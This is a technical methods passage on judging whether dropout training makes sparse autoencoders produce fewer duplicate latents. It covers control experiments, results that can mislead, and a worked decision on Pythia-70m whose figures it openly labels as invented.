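A feature bank favours the type of SAE it was taken from, whether ordinary or dropout-trained. A fair test therefore uses a bank from each type, with duplicates removed, and requires coverage to rise on both. The SAEs used to build the banks need different seeds from the SAEs being tested, because two SAEs with the same starting weights could match partly because neither moved far from them. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' runs, most decoder directions were still close to their random starting values after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86.

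*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) follows a similar rule, using separate seeds for trained SAEs, random-decoder SAEs and the random draws in its measurements. It also begins with sanity checks on altered copies of SAEs. To check a count of duplicates in this way, a team could overwrite 1,000 latents in a trained SAE with slightly tilted copies of others. The count of distinct latents should fall by a little under 1,000, since some of the overwritten latents will already have been duplicates. If it doesn't, the counting code is wrong or the threshold is too strict.

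### Controls that isolate the cause

If dropout produces more distinct latents than the zero-rate baseline, the reason could be that it hides coordinates, that any added noise has this effect, or that it penalizes large weights.

| Control | How to run it | What it means if it works as well as dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Add noise with variance p/(1 − p) · xᵢ² to each coordinate | Setting coordinates to zero isn't essential |
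| Explicit penalty | Corrupt the input, but keep the latents that fired on the clean input | Dropout works by penalizing weights |
| No clean target | Compare the corrupted pass's output with the corrupted activation | Denoising isn't essential, and ordinary data augmentation is enough |
| Deduplication after training | Remove near-copies from an ordinary SAE and briefly retrain the rest | Dropout isn't needed to get a dictionary without copies |
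| L1 term | Add a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss | A much cheaper change is enough |

This Gaussian noise has the same variance as dropout in every coordinate, so any difference between their effects must come from inputs where the noise changes which latents fire.

The explicit weight penalty tests the theory that dropout should make near-copies less useful because the SAE sometimes picks the wrong one. The SAE can't make this mistake if the corrupted pass has to use the latents from the clean pass, without putting their scores through ReLU again. Averaged over masks, the loss of the corrupted pass is then the clean error plus the weight penalty, at exactly dropout's strength. If duplicates fall as much with this control as with ordinary dropout, confusion between near-copies isn't the reason.

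Deduplication after training is a strong baseline because it brings the share of unique latents to 100% by definition. Dropout can beat it only by producing more distinct latents at the same width. Training a wider SAE is another way to get more distinct latents. If 85% of an ordinary SAE's latents are distinct, an SAE that is 18% wider has as many distinct latents as a perfect dictionary of the original width, provided the share stays at 85%. Training it takes about 18% more compute, far less than dropout's extra pass adds.

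The L1 term is worth including because of its results on GPT-2 in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A weight of 0.3 raised the share of all latents that recurred in another run from 46% to 57%, while the error outside the first principal component stayed at 13.9%. It also increased the number of latents partly aligned with that component from 65 to about 1,300, so a team should check whether the L1 term makes nearest neighbours more similar.

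The full comparison takes 35 runs: five seeds each for dropout, the zero-rate baseline, a random decoder and the four controls that need full training. A team that can't do them all should keep the zero-rate baseline, the explicit penalty and deduplication.

### Misleading outcomes

| Result | What may have happened | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of live latents is unique | Duplicates died and nothing replaced them | More dead latents, and no more distinct latents in total |
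| Coverage rises | The bank came from dropout-trained SAEs | No gain on a bank from ordinary SAEs |
| Fewer pairs exceed 0.9 similarity | Pairs moved from just above the threshold to just below it | The gain disappears at 0.85 |
| Fewer near-copies at every threshold | Dropout merged features that were similar but distinct | The lost pairs had fired on different tokens, and the merged latents fire on both sets |
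| More distinct directions | The extra latents fit noise | They don't recur in other runs, and their explanations predict poorly |
| Reconstruction improves | The evaluation used corrupted inputs, or the first principal component dominated the score | No gain on clean inputs outside that component |
| Autointerpretability improves | The scored sample contains more common latents | No gain between latents with similar firing rates |

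Dropout can also reduce duplication without lowering the measured percentage of duplicates, because it can pull neighbouring decoder directions together and push a pair over the similarity threshold. A histogram of nearest-neighbour similarities for each arm would show shifts in either direction, which a single percentage can't.

### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-70m, using five seeds in each arm. It decides beforehand to adopt dropout only if it yields at least 500 more distinct live latents than the zero-rate baseline, coverage rises on both banks, and the error outside the first principal component grows by no more than 2%. The standard deviation across runs is 130 for the distinct latent count and 0.004 for coverage, so the smallest significant differences are about 190 latents and 0.006.

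| SAE (invented results) | Dead | Live latents that are distinct | Distinct latents | Coverage, ordinary bank | Coverage, dropout bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-rate baseline | 3% | 85.2% | 13,540 | 0.210 | 0.200 |
| Dropout at 0.2 | 9% | 92.0% | 13,717 | 0.208 | 0.212 |
| Baseline, stronger auxiliary loss | 2% | 84.5% | 13,568 | 0.211 | 0.201 |
| Dropout, stronger auxiliary loss | 3% | 90.0% | 14,303 | 0.222 | 0.226 |
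| Ordinary SAE with 17,400 latents, stronger auxiliary loss | 2.2% | 84.1% | 14,311 | 0.220 | 0.207 |

In the first comparison, the distinct share rose from 85% to 92%, but three times as many latents died, and the number of distinct latents rose by only 177, which is within the noise. Coverage rose only on the bank that favours dropout. The team therefore rejects this version under its own rule, though it would look like a success if the team reported only the distinct share.

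Since dead latents were the problem, the team doubles the weight of the auxiliary loss in both arms and repeats the test with new seeds. Dropout now passes because it gives 735 more distinct latents, raises coverage significantly on both banks, and keeps the error within the limit.

The team shouldn't adopt input dropout yet. An ordinary SAE that is 6% wider has just as many distinct latents as the dropout SAE and covers about as much of the ordinary bank. It needs 6% more training compute, while dropout needs 100% more. The dropout SAE has clearly higher coverage only on its own bank (0.226 versus 0.207). Those extra matches could be features that ordinary SAEs miss or quirks that dropout-trained SAEs share, so the team should read a sample of them and test whether their explanations predict when they fire. If the explanations fail that test, the wider SAE is the better choice.
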